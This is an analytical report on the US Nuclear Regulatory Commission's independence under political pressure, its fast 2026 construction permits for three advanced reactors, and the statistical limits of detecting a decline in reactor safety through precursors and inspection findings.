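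The danger is greatest when an AI tool drafts the finding. A reviewer who works through the company's calculations before reading the draft checks them independently, but one who starts from a plausible draft may look only for errors in it and miss an accident it leaves out. Experienced reviewers are probably better at spotting such omissions, so the hours AI saves overstate how well it replaces the reviewers who retired.

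The NRC could test whether an AI tool helps reviewers find errors by planting errors in copies of an application and giving the copies to reviewers with and without the tool. Old applications with well-known flaws would make a poor test because the model may have learned about those flaws from the NRC's published reviews.

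## Checking whether safety decisions remain independent

Even a fully staffed agency can reach a wrong finding if someone with power over its reviewers wants a particular answer. Regulatory independence is a regulator's ability to reach safety findings without direction from industry or politicians. President Trump has taken much more control of the NRC than earlier presidents, and the White House openly defends this. It is harder to tell whether that control has changed a technical finding about any reactor. Pressure could reach reviewers through the commissioners' jobs, White House review of rules, the budget, outside officials working in the agency, or safety findings borrowed from other departments.

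### Hiring and firing at the top

When Congress created the NRC in 1974, it gave the commissioners staggered five-year terms and allowed at most three from one party. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On June 13, 2025, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, without citing any of those grounds. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before, according to a March 2026 ProPublica investigation. Hanson had spoken out about the importance of the agency's independence. The White House said that organizations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction".

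The Supreme Court has since made such firings much easier to defend. On June 29, 2026, it ruled 6 to 3 that Congress cannot require a president to have cause for firing members of the Federal Trade Commission, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). In *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Penn State law professor Jud Mathews argues that NRC commissioners have lost their protection too, because the Court made an exception only for the Federal Reserve.

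The NRC must still find reasonable assurance of adequate protection before it licenses a reactor, and courts can review whether it followed the law. But Mathews points out that courts usually act after the agency has decided, and that judges are not experts in reactor safety.

The reasons for other departures are less certain. Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner who wanted to relax rules she considered excessive, announced her resignation in July 2025 and cited her family. Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, reported for E&E News that a White House official had made clear to her at a meeting that Energy Secretary Chris Wright was in charge. Two unnamed people said she was resigning in protest or to avoid being fired, and that she resented not becoming chair. Caputo did not comment. Reports also conflict about how Mirela Gavrilas, the NRC's former top staff official,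 left the agency. Camacho wrote that the agency fired her, while ProPublica wrote that she retired after being shut out of decisions.

### White House review of rules

In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their significant rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews regulations for the White House. The NRC told E&E News that if the agency and that office cannot agree, the president decides.

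Some former officials doubt that the president can lawfully overrule the NRC's commissioners on safety. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarizes a private discussion among former NRC commissioners and senior staff at Columbia University in February 2026. One participant argued that the commissioners must have the final say on safety because a rule needs a majority of their votes. That participant was unsure what would happen in a real dispute and said the public would not find out. A president who can fire commissioners at will may also never need to overrule them.

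The review has made it harder to see how the NRC writes its rules. Greenwald (2026), who heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, writes in a blog post that the public can no longer see the draft proposed and final rules that go to the commissioners, or the commissioners' votes on them. Commissioners used to explain those votes in writing, and a reader could compare the staff's draft with the published rule and see who had wanted any changes. One roundtable participant thought the votes might now stay secret for 20 or 25 years.

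ProPublica also reported that two lawyers from the Executive Office of the President were working on the new rules and appeared on the NRC's regular calendar invitation for that work. The White House replied that "zero lawyers" from that office had been sent to work on rulemaking.

Changes in Department of Energy radiation policy can affect what an NRC reviewer has to find, even though they don't apply directly to a particular reactor's license. In January 2026 the department dropped its principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable". Camacho reports that one aim, according to a memo Chris Wright signed, was to advance talks with the NRC about relaxing the NRC's own standards. ProPublica saw internal documents in which the department considered raising the public dose limit fivefold, and a staff presentation that estimated savings of up to 5 percent on some new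 reactors. If the NRC adopted that limit, the pressure would have changed the standard itself, and a reviewer could correctly approve thinner shielding without anyone distorting the finding.

White House review can also slow the agency down. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion in May 2025, but it went to the White House in July and was still there the following February.

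### Money

The president's budget office reviews the NRC's spending request, and Congress decides how much the agency may spend. Both retain these roles even though fees supply about 93 percent of the agency's fiscal 2026 budget, by the NRC's figures. Politicians have used budgets to influence nuclear licensing before. One roundtable participant cited Yucca Mountain, the proposed waste repository in Nevada, which lost its licensing funds.

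A shortage of money or people can weaken a check even when no one threatens the regulator's budget. ProPublica reported that the NRC's lawyers withdrew from a recent licensing hearing, citing "limited resources". The judge remarked that this had not happened in over 20 years. Neither ProPublica nor E&E News reported a threat to cut the NRC's budget unless it approved a reactor.

### Outside officials in the agency

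Executive Order 14300 gave the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting operation that Elon Musk once led, a part in overhauling the NRC. Adam Blake, the founder of a solar company, came to the agency as part of this work. According to S&P Global, David Wright, then the NRC's chairman, confirmed in writing that one DOGE staff member was on loan from the Energy Department. He also told senators that this person had no supervisor at the NRC. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2025) wrote to the Energy Secretary that the arrangement might break the law.

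Two Energy Department officials told Camacho that Blake had not instructed commissioners how to vote on any specific item. Sludge (2026), an investigative news site, reported that until December 2025 Blake sat on the board of a venture capital firm with several investors from the nuclear industry. That is a possible conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that he did any of them a favor.

Seth Cohen, a lawyer, entered government through DOGE and became the Energy Department's chief counsel for nuclear policy. At a meeting in Idaho in the summer of 2025, he told department staff to assume that the NRC would "do whatever we tell the NRC to do", according to records reviewed by ProPublica. He also sits on the steering committee for the NRC's overhaul, along with the agency's top staff official, Mike King, and its general counsel, David Taggart, who came from the Energy Department.

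The quotation comes from records of the meeting, so it is good evidence of what Cohen expected, but it does not show that NRC reviewers complied. The evidence from inside the agency is less direct. One unnamed official told ProPublica that colleagues "think twice" before raising anything the industry or the White House might dislike. Sources also said that Cohen handed out hats from Valar Atomics, a reactor company, until NRC ethics officials warned him that this probably broke conflict-of-interest rules.

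Cohen did not respond to ProPublica, and the NRC declined to comment. Cohen had reportedly told colleagues that he reported to Trump's adviser Stephen Miller or to an aide of Miller's, but the White House denied this. The Energy Department said it was committed to "the highest standards of safety". Ho Nieh, who replaced David Wright as NRC chairman in January 2026, gave a more general defense in June. *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* (Acharya, 2026) reported that Nieh supported the administration's push for speed but said it was not compromising the agency's safety mission.

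### The "rubber stamp" report

The executive order directed the NRC to create a faster route for reactors that the Energy or Defense Department had already tested, and not to reopen risks that either department had addressed. In *DOGE told regulator to ‘rubber stamp’ nuclear*, Camacho and Behr (2025) reported in July that Blake, an administration official, had gone further. Three unnamed people said he had told the NRC's chairman and senior staff to expect to approve such reactors more or less automatically, and two of them said he used the words "rubber stamp". Blake and the White House did not respond, the Energy Department referred to the executive order, and an NRC spokesperson said the agency looked forward to working with both departments.

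In September, David Wright confirmed part of this story to a Senate committee but attributed the remark to Cohen. He testified that he replied, "We don't rubber-stamp anything at the NRC." Another person familiar with the meeting told Camacho that Wright had mischaracterized Cohen, and that Cohen had proposed having NRC staff join the Energy Department's reviews so that both agencies could examine a reactor at the same time. The reports also differ on whether the meeting took place in May or early June.

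Wright's testimony makes the report more credible, since he was present and spoke on the record, but he also said he had refused. The NRC staff's January 2026 guidance is closer to the milder version of the proposal. Under it, NRC staff may observe a developer's work with either department, ask questions and give feedback on safety, and the NRC keeps its authority over commercial reactors.

If NRC staff join the Energy Department's review early and can still reject a weak analysis later, the NRC may learn more about the reactor than it would from a written application. But if they cannot reopen the department's conclusions, a mistake could reach commercial plants without a second check. The department also promotes nuclear power. One roundtable participant said its reviews were much less transparent than the NRC's and relied on internal orders that the secretary could change at any time.

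The NRC has also issued a rule on using earlier reactor authorizations in commercial reviews, effective November 25 according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. Stephen Burns, a former NRC chair, had called the January guidance a "good thing" but told Camacho the real test would be what the NRC did with designs the departments had already approved.

### How much independence the NRC ever had

Burns and two other former chairs made the critics' case in *Why the US must protect the independence of its nuclear regulator*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Burns, Macfarlane and Meserve, 2025). They objected that the order's deadlines apply even when a design raises safety questions nobody has evaluated before, and warned that combining promotion with regulation was "a recipe for corner-cutting at best and catastrophe at worst". They also expected commercial harm, because an NRC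 license helps an American company sell its design abroad. In their view, the NRC was already becoming faster before the White House intervened.

In a letter to Congress the same day, *The Importance of Maintaining Nuclear Safety*, Burns and Ostendorff (2025) wrote with the support of 27 former senior regulators that DOGE and the White House budget office should deal only with finances and organization. If either office directed safety requirements, it would conflict with the law that gives this authority to the NRC.

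Participants in the Columbia roundtable added that a president who opposed nuclear power could use the same methods against the industry. One participant did not think the past year's events necessarily raised an immediate safety concern, but thought today's decisions could cause trouble later, when the people who made them had left government and nobody could hold them accountable.

Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, argues that the NRC has never been free of politics and that Congress designed it that way. Presidents choose the commissioners, sometimes to tighten rules, loosen them or block Yucca Mountain. Stein also thinks too little accountability can do harm. In 2011 four commissioners complained to President Obama's chief of staff that their chairman, Jaczko, was intimidating NRC staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Obama did not remove him, and the problem continued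 for months.

Both sides consider it critical that nobody pressure the NRC into approving a reactor whose safety evaluation is unfinished or unfavorable. Stein relies on the agency's internal checks to prevent this. The staff work largely apart from the commissioners, the ACRS gives its own advice in public, and employees can file a formal dissent, called a differing professional opinion.

Stein is right that a regulator can answer to elected officials and still make sound technical findings. His argument is weaker as a defense of what has happened since he wrote it, because it predates the Supreme Court's ruling and the checks he relies on work only if employees are willing to use them. Accountability also requires that the public can see who made a decision, which is harder when commissioners' votes on rules are secret.

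Burns has since written about the NRC in a less alarmed tone. In *Maintaining the Credibility and Independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026), a May article in *The National Interest*, he repeated his concerns about the order, including the role of DOGE and the risk of rubber-stamping. But he noted that several of the order's reforms follow from laws that both parties supported. The article's introductory summary credits the NRC with moving quickly while "working to preserve" its independence and rigor. This carries some weight coming from a critic, but it does not establish that the NRC has preserved its independence.

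### Signs of a bent finding

A finding is bent if reviewers or their managers reach it because someone wants it, even though their own evidence does not support it. Outsiders can rarely observe the motive, so they have to look for signs of it in the record. Each sign below also has an innocent explanation, and the most important test is whether the NRC wrote down a convincing reason at the time. The last column shows how each sign applies to the permit the NRC granted in March 2026 for TerraPower's Kemmerer reactor in Wyoming.

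| Sign | Innocent explanation | Kemmerer permit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Managers overrule a reviewer | They have better evidence and explain it | None reported |
| Staff file a formal dissent | Experts can disagree about a safe design | None mentioned in the Commission's order |
| A conclusion changes between drafts without explanation | New data arrived, or the company changed the design | None reported |
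| The NRC sets aside an ACRS objection | The staff answered it in writing | The committee supported the permit |

The commissioners approved the permit unanimously, according to Foley Hoag's *TerraPower Successfully Navigates The NRC Permitting Process* (2026). The two Democrats among them had told senators the previous September that Trump might fire them at any time if they crossed him, so their votes are weaker evidence of independence than they would once have been. The commissioners also did not conduct a new safety analysis. They explained in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2026) that they judge whether the staff's review was sufficient and do not "second-guess" its technical findings unless the review is incomplete, inadequate or poorly explained. They could therefore approve a permit based on a distorted staff finding if the explanation for it was plausible.

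The Union of Concerned Scientists made the most specific allegation about a reactor decision in *NRC’s Rushed Approval of Bill Gates’ Experimental Wyoming Nuclear Reactor* (2025), saying that political pressure had made the staff curtail the Kemmerer review and finish nine months early. The staff attributed the early finish to a core team, more audits and shorter documents. Both explanations could be true, since managers might have adopted those methods partly to satisfy the White House.

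The group's best evidence is that the staff "did not come to a final determination" on whether the reactor's unconventional containment was adequate. The law allows the staff to postpone that finding at this stage, and reviewers under orders to approve everything would have had less reason to record the gap so plainly. But Edwin Lyman, the group's director of nuclear power safety, argues that adding a conventional containment after construction starts would be utterly impractical. If he is right, reviewers will face the most pressure when TerraPower applies for its operating license, after most of the money has been spent.

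ProPublica and E&E News had sources inside the NRC, and neither reported that anyone had overruled a reviewer's safety finding on a particular reactor. This counts against the claim that the agency was already approving whatever the White House wanted. But both investigations appeared by March 2026, so they don't cover later licenses.

The lack of known dissents is also less reassuring if employees are afraid to dissent. Suppose that 10 of every 100 findings are compromised, and that staff never dissent from a sound one. If they dissent from six of the ten compromised findings, four of the remaining 94 findings are compromised, or about 4 percent. If fear cuts the number of dissents to two, eight of the remaining 98 are compromised, or about 8 percent. The record would show fewer dissents, but a finding without one would be about twice as likely to be compromised.

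## Reading the construction permits issued in 2026

The NRC issued three construction permits for advanced reactors in 2026, and they are the best evidence so far of how its staff review reactors on an 18-month schedule. TerraPower received the first on March 9 for its Kemmerer plant in Wyoming, five days after the commissioners authorized it. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, received the second on September 29 for the Clinch River site near Oak Ridge. A subsidiary of the chemical company Dow received the third on November 9 for Long Mott, a Texas plant that would use reactors from the developer X-energy.

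The months in the table run from the day the NRC accepted each application.

| | Kemmerer | Clinch River | Long Mott |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reactors | One of 345 megawatts, with liquid sodium coolant | One of 300 megawatts, a boiling water design | Four of 80 megawatts, with helium coolant |
| Accepted | May 21, 2024 | July 9, 2025 | May 12, 2025 |
| Months planned to safety evaluation | 27, later 19 | 16 | 18 |
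| Actual months to safety evaluation | 18 | 12 | 18 |
| Months to permit | 21.6 | 14.7 | 17.9 |

The NRC finished all three safety evaluations on time or early. Long Mott's 18-month schedule covered only the safety evaluation, but the NRC issued the permit within that time too. The permit came 10 days after the evaluation, compared with about three months for each of the other plants. The NRC's looser hearing procedure probably made the shorter gap possible.

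The drug studies suggest looking for hurried work just before a deadline. That concern applies least to Clinch River, where the staff finished about five months early and could have taken more time if needed. Long Mott's permit came three days before the end of month 18.

### What the permits leave open

A construction permit is a weak test of a fast review because the design is still preliminary and the hardest findings come later. In their order on Kemmerer, the NRC commissioners wrote that their decision "does not constitute approval of the design". TerraPower had not asked for approval of any safety feature. The staff made no finding that any particular feature was safe, but they accepted that TerraPower's research program should settle the open safety questions before construction ends, which the company expects by February 2031.

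Suppose a design has ten serious flaws, but only three are visible in the preliminary drawings. A careful review finds all three, and a hurried one finds two. Both leave at least seven flaws for the operating-license review, and an outsider comparing the two safety evaluations might see little difference.

The table lists some of the questions that remain at Kemmerer and Clinch River. They come from the staff's testimony to the commissioners, *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (King, 2025), and from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* (2026), which covers Clinch River.

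| Plant | Open question | Where the answer should come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kemmerer | Will the barriers that replace a conventional containment hold in enough radioactive material? | Final accident analysis |
| Kemmerer | Could sodium and molten salt react in the heat exchangers? | Research, with yearly reports to the NRC |
| Kemmerer | How likely are accidents caused by earthquakes, internal fires and floods, or high winds? | Completed risk assessment |
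| Clinch River | Will water circulate steadily without pumps, especially at startup? | Tests at the first plant |
| Clinch River | What would happen if all three trains of the main emergency cooling system failed? | Backup features that TVA has promised to describe |
| Clinch River | Will a new type of steel-and-concrete structure perform as expected? | Review of the detailed design |

The committee supported both permits. At Clinch River, it wants tests during initial startup to confirm that the water circulates steadily, since few reactors have worked this way. Some of the evidence will therefore be available only after the NRC has licensed the plant to operate.

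Long Mott's safety will depend heavily on its fuel, which consists of tiny particles, each with a coating that is supposed to trap radioactive material even at very high temperatures. According to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026), this should allow an emergency planning zone of 400 meters, instead of the usual 10 miles for conventional reactors. A zone that small would be hard to justify if the coatings leaked more than expected, so the staff will need convincing evidence about the fuel before the plant operates. A subcommittee of the ACRS met to examine the application on September 15, about six weeks before the staff finished their evaluation.

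Kemmerer's permit has six conditions. TerraPower must map the rock in its excavations, tell the NRC when its expert panel meets to judge the final safety case, and put someone sufficiently independent of cost and schedule in charge of quality assurance. It must also report every year on its sodium-salt research and the durability of its materials and, by the end of 2026, finish assessing how those materials could degrade. King describes the conditions as "confirmatory", meaning the staff's findings do not depend on them. They will give the NRC early warning of a problem, but a worrying report would not by itself stop construction.

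The staff found things to fix even at the preliminary stage. TerraPower had not completed an assessment of earthquake risk, so the staff considered what would happen if an earthquake caused several failures at once. As a result, the company changed how it would protect some equipment, including pipes containing sodium. This counts against the claim that the staff approved whatever they received.

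The same record shows that some of the work came late. TerraPower submitted the revised safety analysis with those changes on October 3, 2025, and replaced parts of two chapters on November 19. The staff completed their evaluation that month. They had discussed many of the changes with the company beforehand, and the November revisions may have been minor, but those two chapters are the best place to start checking whether the review was rushed.

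### Why the reviews were fast

Much of the work on Clinch River was done before the official review period began. TVA had held an early site permit since 2019, which established that the site was suitable for small reactors, so the NRC did not compare alternative sites again in its environmental review. According to World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026), the reactor also builds on the ESBWR, which the NRC had already certified. The ACRS had reviewed reports on some of the BWRX-300's main safety systems as early as 2020.

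The staff first estimated that the Clinch River review would take 25,000 hours. Vivanco (2026) told TVA in *Clinch River Nuclear Site, Unit 1, Construction Permit Application Review Status* that the staff had cut the estimate by a third, to 16,500 hours. That is less than a fifth of the average for past combined licenses, but it excludes the site review. Adding the average for an early site permit, 29,104 hours, brings the total to about 45,600, slightly more than the combined license that took the fewest hours, which also covered a much more complete design.

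The staff had an advance version of their Clinch River evaluation by December 29, 2025, less than six months after accepting the application. The committee did not finish its review until June. The staff were still working for part of that time, and finished evaluating a separate report on the reactor's stability in May.

The staff did postpone one substantial piece of work. GE Vernova Hitachi, the reactor's designer, organized its safety case around its own method, which relies on several independent layers of protection. The staff had not finished reviewing that method and decided that a construction permit did not require them to. The method conflicts in one respect with how the NRC has applied its rules on relatively common malfunctions, and the staff left that conflict for the operating license. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found the method acceptable at this stage and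 praised it as a way to organize a safety case, but also called for "timely reconciliation" with the rules.

Long Mott had less of a head start on its site. X-energy had been talking to the NRC since 2018, seven years before it applied, but still said the review could take up to 30 months, according to ANS's *X-energy, Dow apply to build an advanced reactor project in Texas*. The NRC accepted the application even though some of its site analysis relied on regional data. Muñiz (2026) reports in *Long Mott Generating Station Construction Permit Application Review Status* that the company promised to send site-specific data later and did so on schedule.

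The NRC started the review clock before those data arrived, accepting the risk that they would show something unexpected. This helped the applicant, but it could have left the staff with a new problem and little time to examine it.

For Kemmerer, the staff reviewed 13 supporting reports alongside the application instead of finishing those reviews first. They also reduced the legal review, asking the agency's lawyers to examine only the parts of the evaluation that the staff considered riskiest. The lawyers were not checking the engineering, so the direct effect on safety is probably small, but the staff decided how much of their own work the lawyers would see. The NRC plans to continue this practice for advanced reactors.

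### The objections to Kemmerer

The Union of Concerned Scientists published the most detailed criticism of these permits in December 2025, after the staff finished their evaluation of Kemmerer. The group's Edwin Lyman argued that the reactor could become a "Cowboy Chernobyl". He objected that it lacks a conventional containment, that liquid sodium can catch fire, and that the reactor has instabilities that could cause a rapid, uncontrolled rise in power.

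Instead of a containment building, TerraPower's design uses what the NRC calls a functional containment, a series of barriers that together hold in radioactive material. For material in the core, the barriers are the metal cladding around the fuel, the boundary of the cooling system and an enclosed area above the reactor. The NRC staff argue mainly that the sodium coolant stays near atmospheric pressure, so little force would push radioactive material out. Water in a conventional reactor is under high pressure and can suddenly turn to steam, which is one reason such reactors need a strong containment.

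This is a good reason to allow a different kind of barrier, but it doesn't show that these barriers are sufficient. Some of them will not meet the standards for safety-grade equipment. The staff left the question open, and the ACRS listed it among the matters needing special attention during the operating-license review.

The staff agree with Lyman that sodium is a serious fire hazard. It reacts with air, water and concrete, and if sodium from around the core burns, the smoke can contain radioactive material. TerraPower plans to cover the sodium with an inert gas, surround the reactor vessel with a second vessel to catch leaks, and install leak detectors. A loop of molten salt will separate the steam equipment from the reactor, which greatly reduces the chance of a reaction between sodium and water. But the salt could also react with sodium, and workers will still have to move used fuel from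 sodium into water.

The commissioners asked whether existing fire standards were suitable for sodium. The staff and TerraPower replied that the standards were adequate for a preliminary design and that detailed plans would depend on the final layout. That answer is reasonable for a construction permit but does little to settle Lyman's objection.

The staff's answer on sudden power increases is less satisfactory. They cite the fuel's favorable physics and a highly reliable shutdown system, and conclude that events that could melt much of the fuel are too rare to include among the accidents the plant must be designed to withstand. That conclusion depends partly on a preliminary risk assessment that does not yet cover earthquakes or fires. The committee wants to look more closely at how the reactor would respond to sudden power increases before the plant operates.

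Lyman's comparison with Chernobyl is still too strong for the evidence he gives. According to King, Kemmerer's design most resembles the Experimental Breeder Reactor II, an earlier American reactor that also sat in a pool of sodium. Earlier reactors have demonstrated most of its main features separately, though none combined them all.

Lyman's most persuasive objection is about timing. The NRC replies that it will not allow the plant to operate until the final design gives reasonable assurance of safety, and that inspections and yearly reports will reveal problems sooner. But TerraPower began construction in April 2026, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026), and Lyman's group puts the plant's cost at $10 billion. A major correction becomes harder to order as more of the plant is finished, as was the case at the plants the Kemeny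 Commission studied.

The other two projects have more time to make corrections cheaply, because TVA has not announced a construction date and Dow does not expect to consider even a preliminary investment decision until 2027. For the same reason, their fast permits have not yet brought either project closer to supplying electricity. If Dow takes another two years to decide, a review six months longer might not have delayed the plant.

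### An extended review

The NRC has moved a deadline when an applicant needed more time. The French company Orano wants to build a plant in Oak Ridge to enrich uranium for reactor fuel. The NRC had planned to finish its review in 12 months, by April 30, 2027, but in October 2026 it moved the date to June 20, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC extends Project Ike review timetable* (2026).

Orano had asked for more time to answer the staff's questions. The original schedule also assumed that the company would compare its plant in detail with a similar one that the NRC licensed in 2011. Orano did not do so, and the staff found that the two applications had less in common than the company had suggested. The staff therefore had to do new work where they had expected to reuse their earlier review.

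NRC Chairman Ho Nieh gave a broader assurance in September. In an interview for *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (Murphy, 2026), he said the agency would not issue a decision "if it's not safe" and would take more time when necessary. The Orano extension supports this only in part. The company wanted the delay and said it would not affect the planned start of operations in 2031, so the decision was an easy one for the NRC. Stronger evidence would be a reactor review that the staff extended because of their own doubts, against the wishes of a company that had answered every question on time. None of the three reactor reviews was such a case.

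### Faster work or a different standard

Some differences between the 2026 permits and older ones have little to do with speed. The Commission approved the idea of functional containment in 2018, and in 2020 the staff endorsed the method TerraPower used to decide which accidents and equipment matter most. The method creates a middle category for equipment that is important to safety but does not have to meet the strictest rules. Manufacturers can build this equipment to ordinary industrial codes, with extra measures to make it reliable. The staff had to exempt TerraPower from several rules to allow this, and did so on their own initiative.

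| Change | Plant | Effect on the review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reuse of findings about the site | Clinch River | Less repeated work |
| Review of supporting reports alongside the application | Kemmerer | Less waiting |
| Legal review of selected chapters only | Kemmerer | Less checking |
| Short environmental assessment in place of a full statement | Long Mott | Less checking, mostly of matters other than reactor safety |
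| Functional containment | Kemmerer | Different standard, from 2018 |
| Middle category of safety equipment | Kemmerer | Different standard, from 2020 |

The NRC's use of a shorter environmental assessment for Long Mott, instead of a full statement, could have either reduced scrutiny or cut unnecessary work. ANS's *Dow gets EA/FONSI for Seadrift project* (2026) reports that the NRC chose the shorter assessment because the plant would have a limited footprint on an existing industrial site. The agency had said it would prepare a full statement if the assessment found significant effects, which is a sensible safeguard as long as the assessment is thorough enough to find them.

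If reviews of future permit applications become shorter, it will be harder to tell whether the staff are working more efficiently or have fewer requirements to check, because the NRC is rewriting many of its rules at once. In July 2026 it proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, describes it as possibly the most consequential in a generation, with decades of modernization combined in one rule.

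The NRC has also proposed dropping the rule that companies keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Under this rule, staying below the legal limit is not enough if a company could reduce doses further at reasonable cost. Suppose a worker at a new plant would receive 2 rem a year, below the legal limit of 5 for workers, and affordable shielding would cut this to 1. Reviewers now have to consider whether the company should add the shielding. Without the rule, they could just check that the dose is under the limit, which would shorten the review but leave the worker receiving 2 rem a year instead of 1.

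Whether the shielding is worth its cost depends on the health effects of low radiation doses, which are disputed. Evidence about how well the NRC reviews reactors cannot settle that dispute.

Neither proposal was final in September, when Nieh told Murphy that the NRC would publish its new rules in final form from late 2026 until well into 2027. The three permits therefore preceded most of the overhaul, which makes them easier to compare with earlier permits. The operating licenses may not be as easy to compare with earlier licenses. The staff reviewed only TerraPower's plans for developing its approach to radiation protection and left the final version for later. If the NRC drops the dose rule before TerraPower applies to operate Kemmerer, it will judge the finished reactor under a different radiation standard from the one it used for the construction permit.

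## Choosing measures that would show a loss of safety

None of the plants that received permits in 2026 is running, so nobody can judge their reviews by how well the reactors work. Even once the reactors are running, accident counts, the most obvious measure, will show almost nothing for decades.

Suppose fifty new reactors each have a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year, about the figure for a conventional plant. The number of core damage accidents to expect in ten years is:

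50 reactors × 10 years × 1/100,000 = 0.005

If hurried reviews let through enough flaws to make these reactors ten times as dangerous as claimed, the expected number of accidents rises to 0.05, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.05), or about 95 percent. If they were as safe as claimed, that chance would be 99.5 percent. Someone who started with even odds that the reactors were ten times as dangerous as claimed should still put the chance at 49 percent after ten years without an accident. The country would have to run all fifty of the more dangerous reactors for about 320 years to have an 80 percent chance of seeing even one accident.

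### Near misses

Accident precursors, which are events that could have led to core damage if further failures had occurred, are more common. NRC analysts find most of them in the reports that plant owners file after certain failures. Broken equipment generally counts as a precursor if it raised the chance of core damage by at least one in a million. In July 2024, for example, a reactor at the South Texas plant lost outside power and shut down, and its emergency diesel generators started. The analysts estimated a 4 in a million chance that this event would lead to core damage.

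Suppose the NRC knows that precursors normally occur ten times a year, and wants to detect a 30 percent rise, to 13. It accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a real rise. Random variation in a count is roughly its square root, so the number of years needed, n, follows from:

13n − 10n = 1.645 × √(10n) + 0.842 × √(13n)

√n = (5.20 + 3.04) ÷ 3 = 2.75

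n = about 7.5 years

The actual baseline is lower, so detection takes longer. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, or 7.4 a year, including ten in 2024.

| True rise in precursors | Years to detect it from 10 a year | Years to detect it from 7.4 a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 64 | 86 |
| 30% | 7.5 | 10 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3.9 |
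| 100% | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Even these times are optimistic, because they were calculated as if the baseline were known exactly. A count of 74 could easily be 10 percent too high or too low by chance. An analyst who compared the ten years to 2024 with the next ten would detect a 30 percent rise only a little more than half the time. A longer baseline would not help much, since precursors were considerably more common in the early 2000s. The yearly total also varies more than the formula assumes, because one fault can produce two precursors. In 2024, for example, a single failed diesel generator at the Susquehanna plant counted as a precursor at both of its reactors.

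Hunter found no significant trend over the decade and took this as a sign that the NRC's oversight and licensing "remain effective". The data are too sparse to support that conclusion, because a moderate rise could have gone unnoticed. Adding up the risk from each event, instead of counting events, doesn't solve the problem. Two of the 74 precursors accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk, so the sum depends mostly on whether a rare, severe event fell within the period.

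Precursors are also a poor measure of recent licensing. They come from about 95 reactors, nearly all licensed decades ago, and mostly reflect how well the owners maintain those reactors. If ten new reactors started from the same precursor rate as the old ones, it would take almost a century to detect a 30 percent rise among the new reactors.

### Inspection findings

NRC inspectors record hundreds of problems a year at running plants, which should make a change easier to detect. According to the NRC, they documented 489 findings in 2024, 299 in 2025 and 122 in the first half of 2026. The 39 percent fall from 2024 to 2025 is suspiciously large, though plants may have improved. Since July 2025 the NRC has told inspectors to check the minimum number of items that each procedure allows, rather than the average number. A government shutdown that autumn left about 4 percent of the year's routine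 inspections undone. The more serious findings did not fall, with five in 2024 and six in 2025 according to the regional figures, but these numbers are too small to prove much.

Dividing findings by inspection hours gives a fairer comparison. The NRC spent 184,433 staff hours on routine inspections in 2025 and 38,564 in the first quarter of 2026, when it documented 62 findings:

2025: 299 ÷ 184.4 thousand hours = 1.62 per thousand hours

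Early 2026: 62 ÷ 38.6 thousand hours = 1.61 per thousand hours

The rate hardly changed. One quarter is a short period, but the lower pace of findings in early 2026 seems more likely to reflect less inspection than improvements at the plants.

Comparisons will soon become harder. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, proposed cutting direct inspection hours by 38 percent and changing the threshold at which inspectors document a minor problem. The commissioners approved both changes in March. The new threshold took effect on April 30 and the new inspection program on July 1. The NRC said in a news release that the new threshold would result in fewer findings of very low safety significance. If the number of findings falls after those dates, the decline won't show whether the plants improved, and a moderate increase in problems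 could go unnoticed.

King had a reasonable argument for inspecting less. Since 2000, the yearly number of accident precursors has fallen by about 60 percent and sudden reactor shutdowns by about half, while the inspection hours required at a typical site have fallen by only 7 percent. But King acknowledged that these trends cannot show exactly how many hours are necessary. Inspections may also be one reason the plants improved.

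Supporters of the new threshold point out that it affects only what inspectors write down, and that owners must still correct every violation. In a published vote, one commissioner made this argument and asked the staff to describe the corrections in public inspection reports. That would let outsiders count some of the problems that no longer appear as findings. At least one NRC employee formally objected to the new threshold. King sent the objection and management's answer to the commissioners, but the NRC did not make either public.

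The NRC could keep its old figures useful by having inspectors judge a random tenth of new problems under both thresholds for a year or two. It could also give more weight to failures that are evident without an inspection, such as a pump that does not start. King found that the number of these failures had changed much less than the number of problems identified by inspectors, which fell sharply after 2015, partly because the agency trained inspectors to apply the threshold more consistently.

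The NRC's overall ratings of plants are even less informative. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, 90 of 95 reactors were in the top category for 2025. Many plants could become somewhat less safe without leaving that category.

### Signals from the reviews themselves

Evidence about a new reactor's review has to come mainly from the review itself and from what happens during construction. Some of this evidence is already available, but each kind can be misleading.

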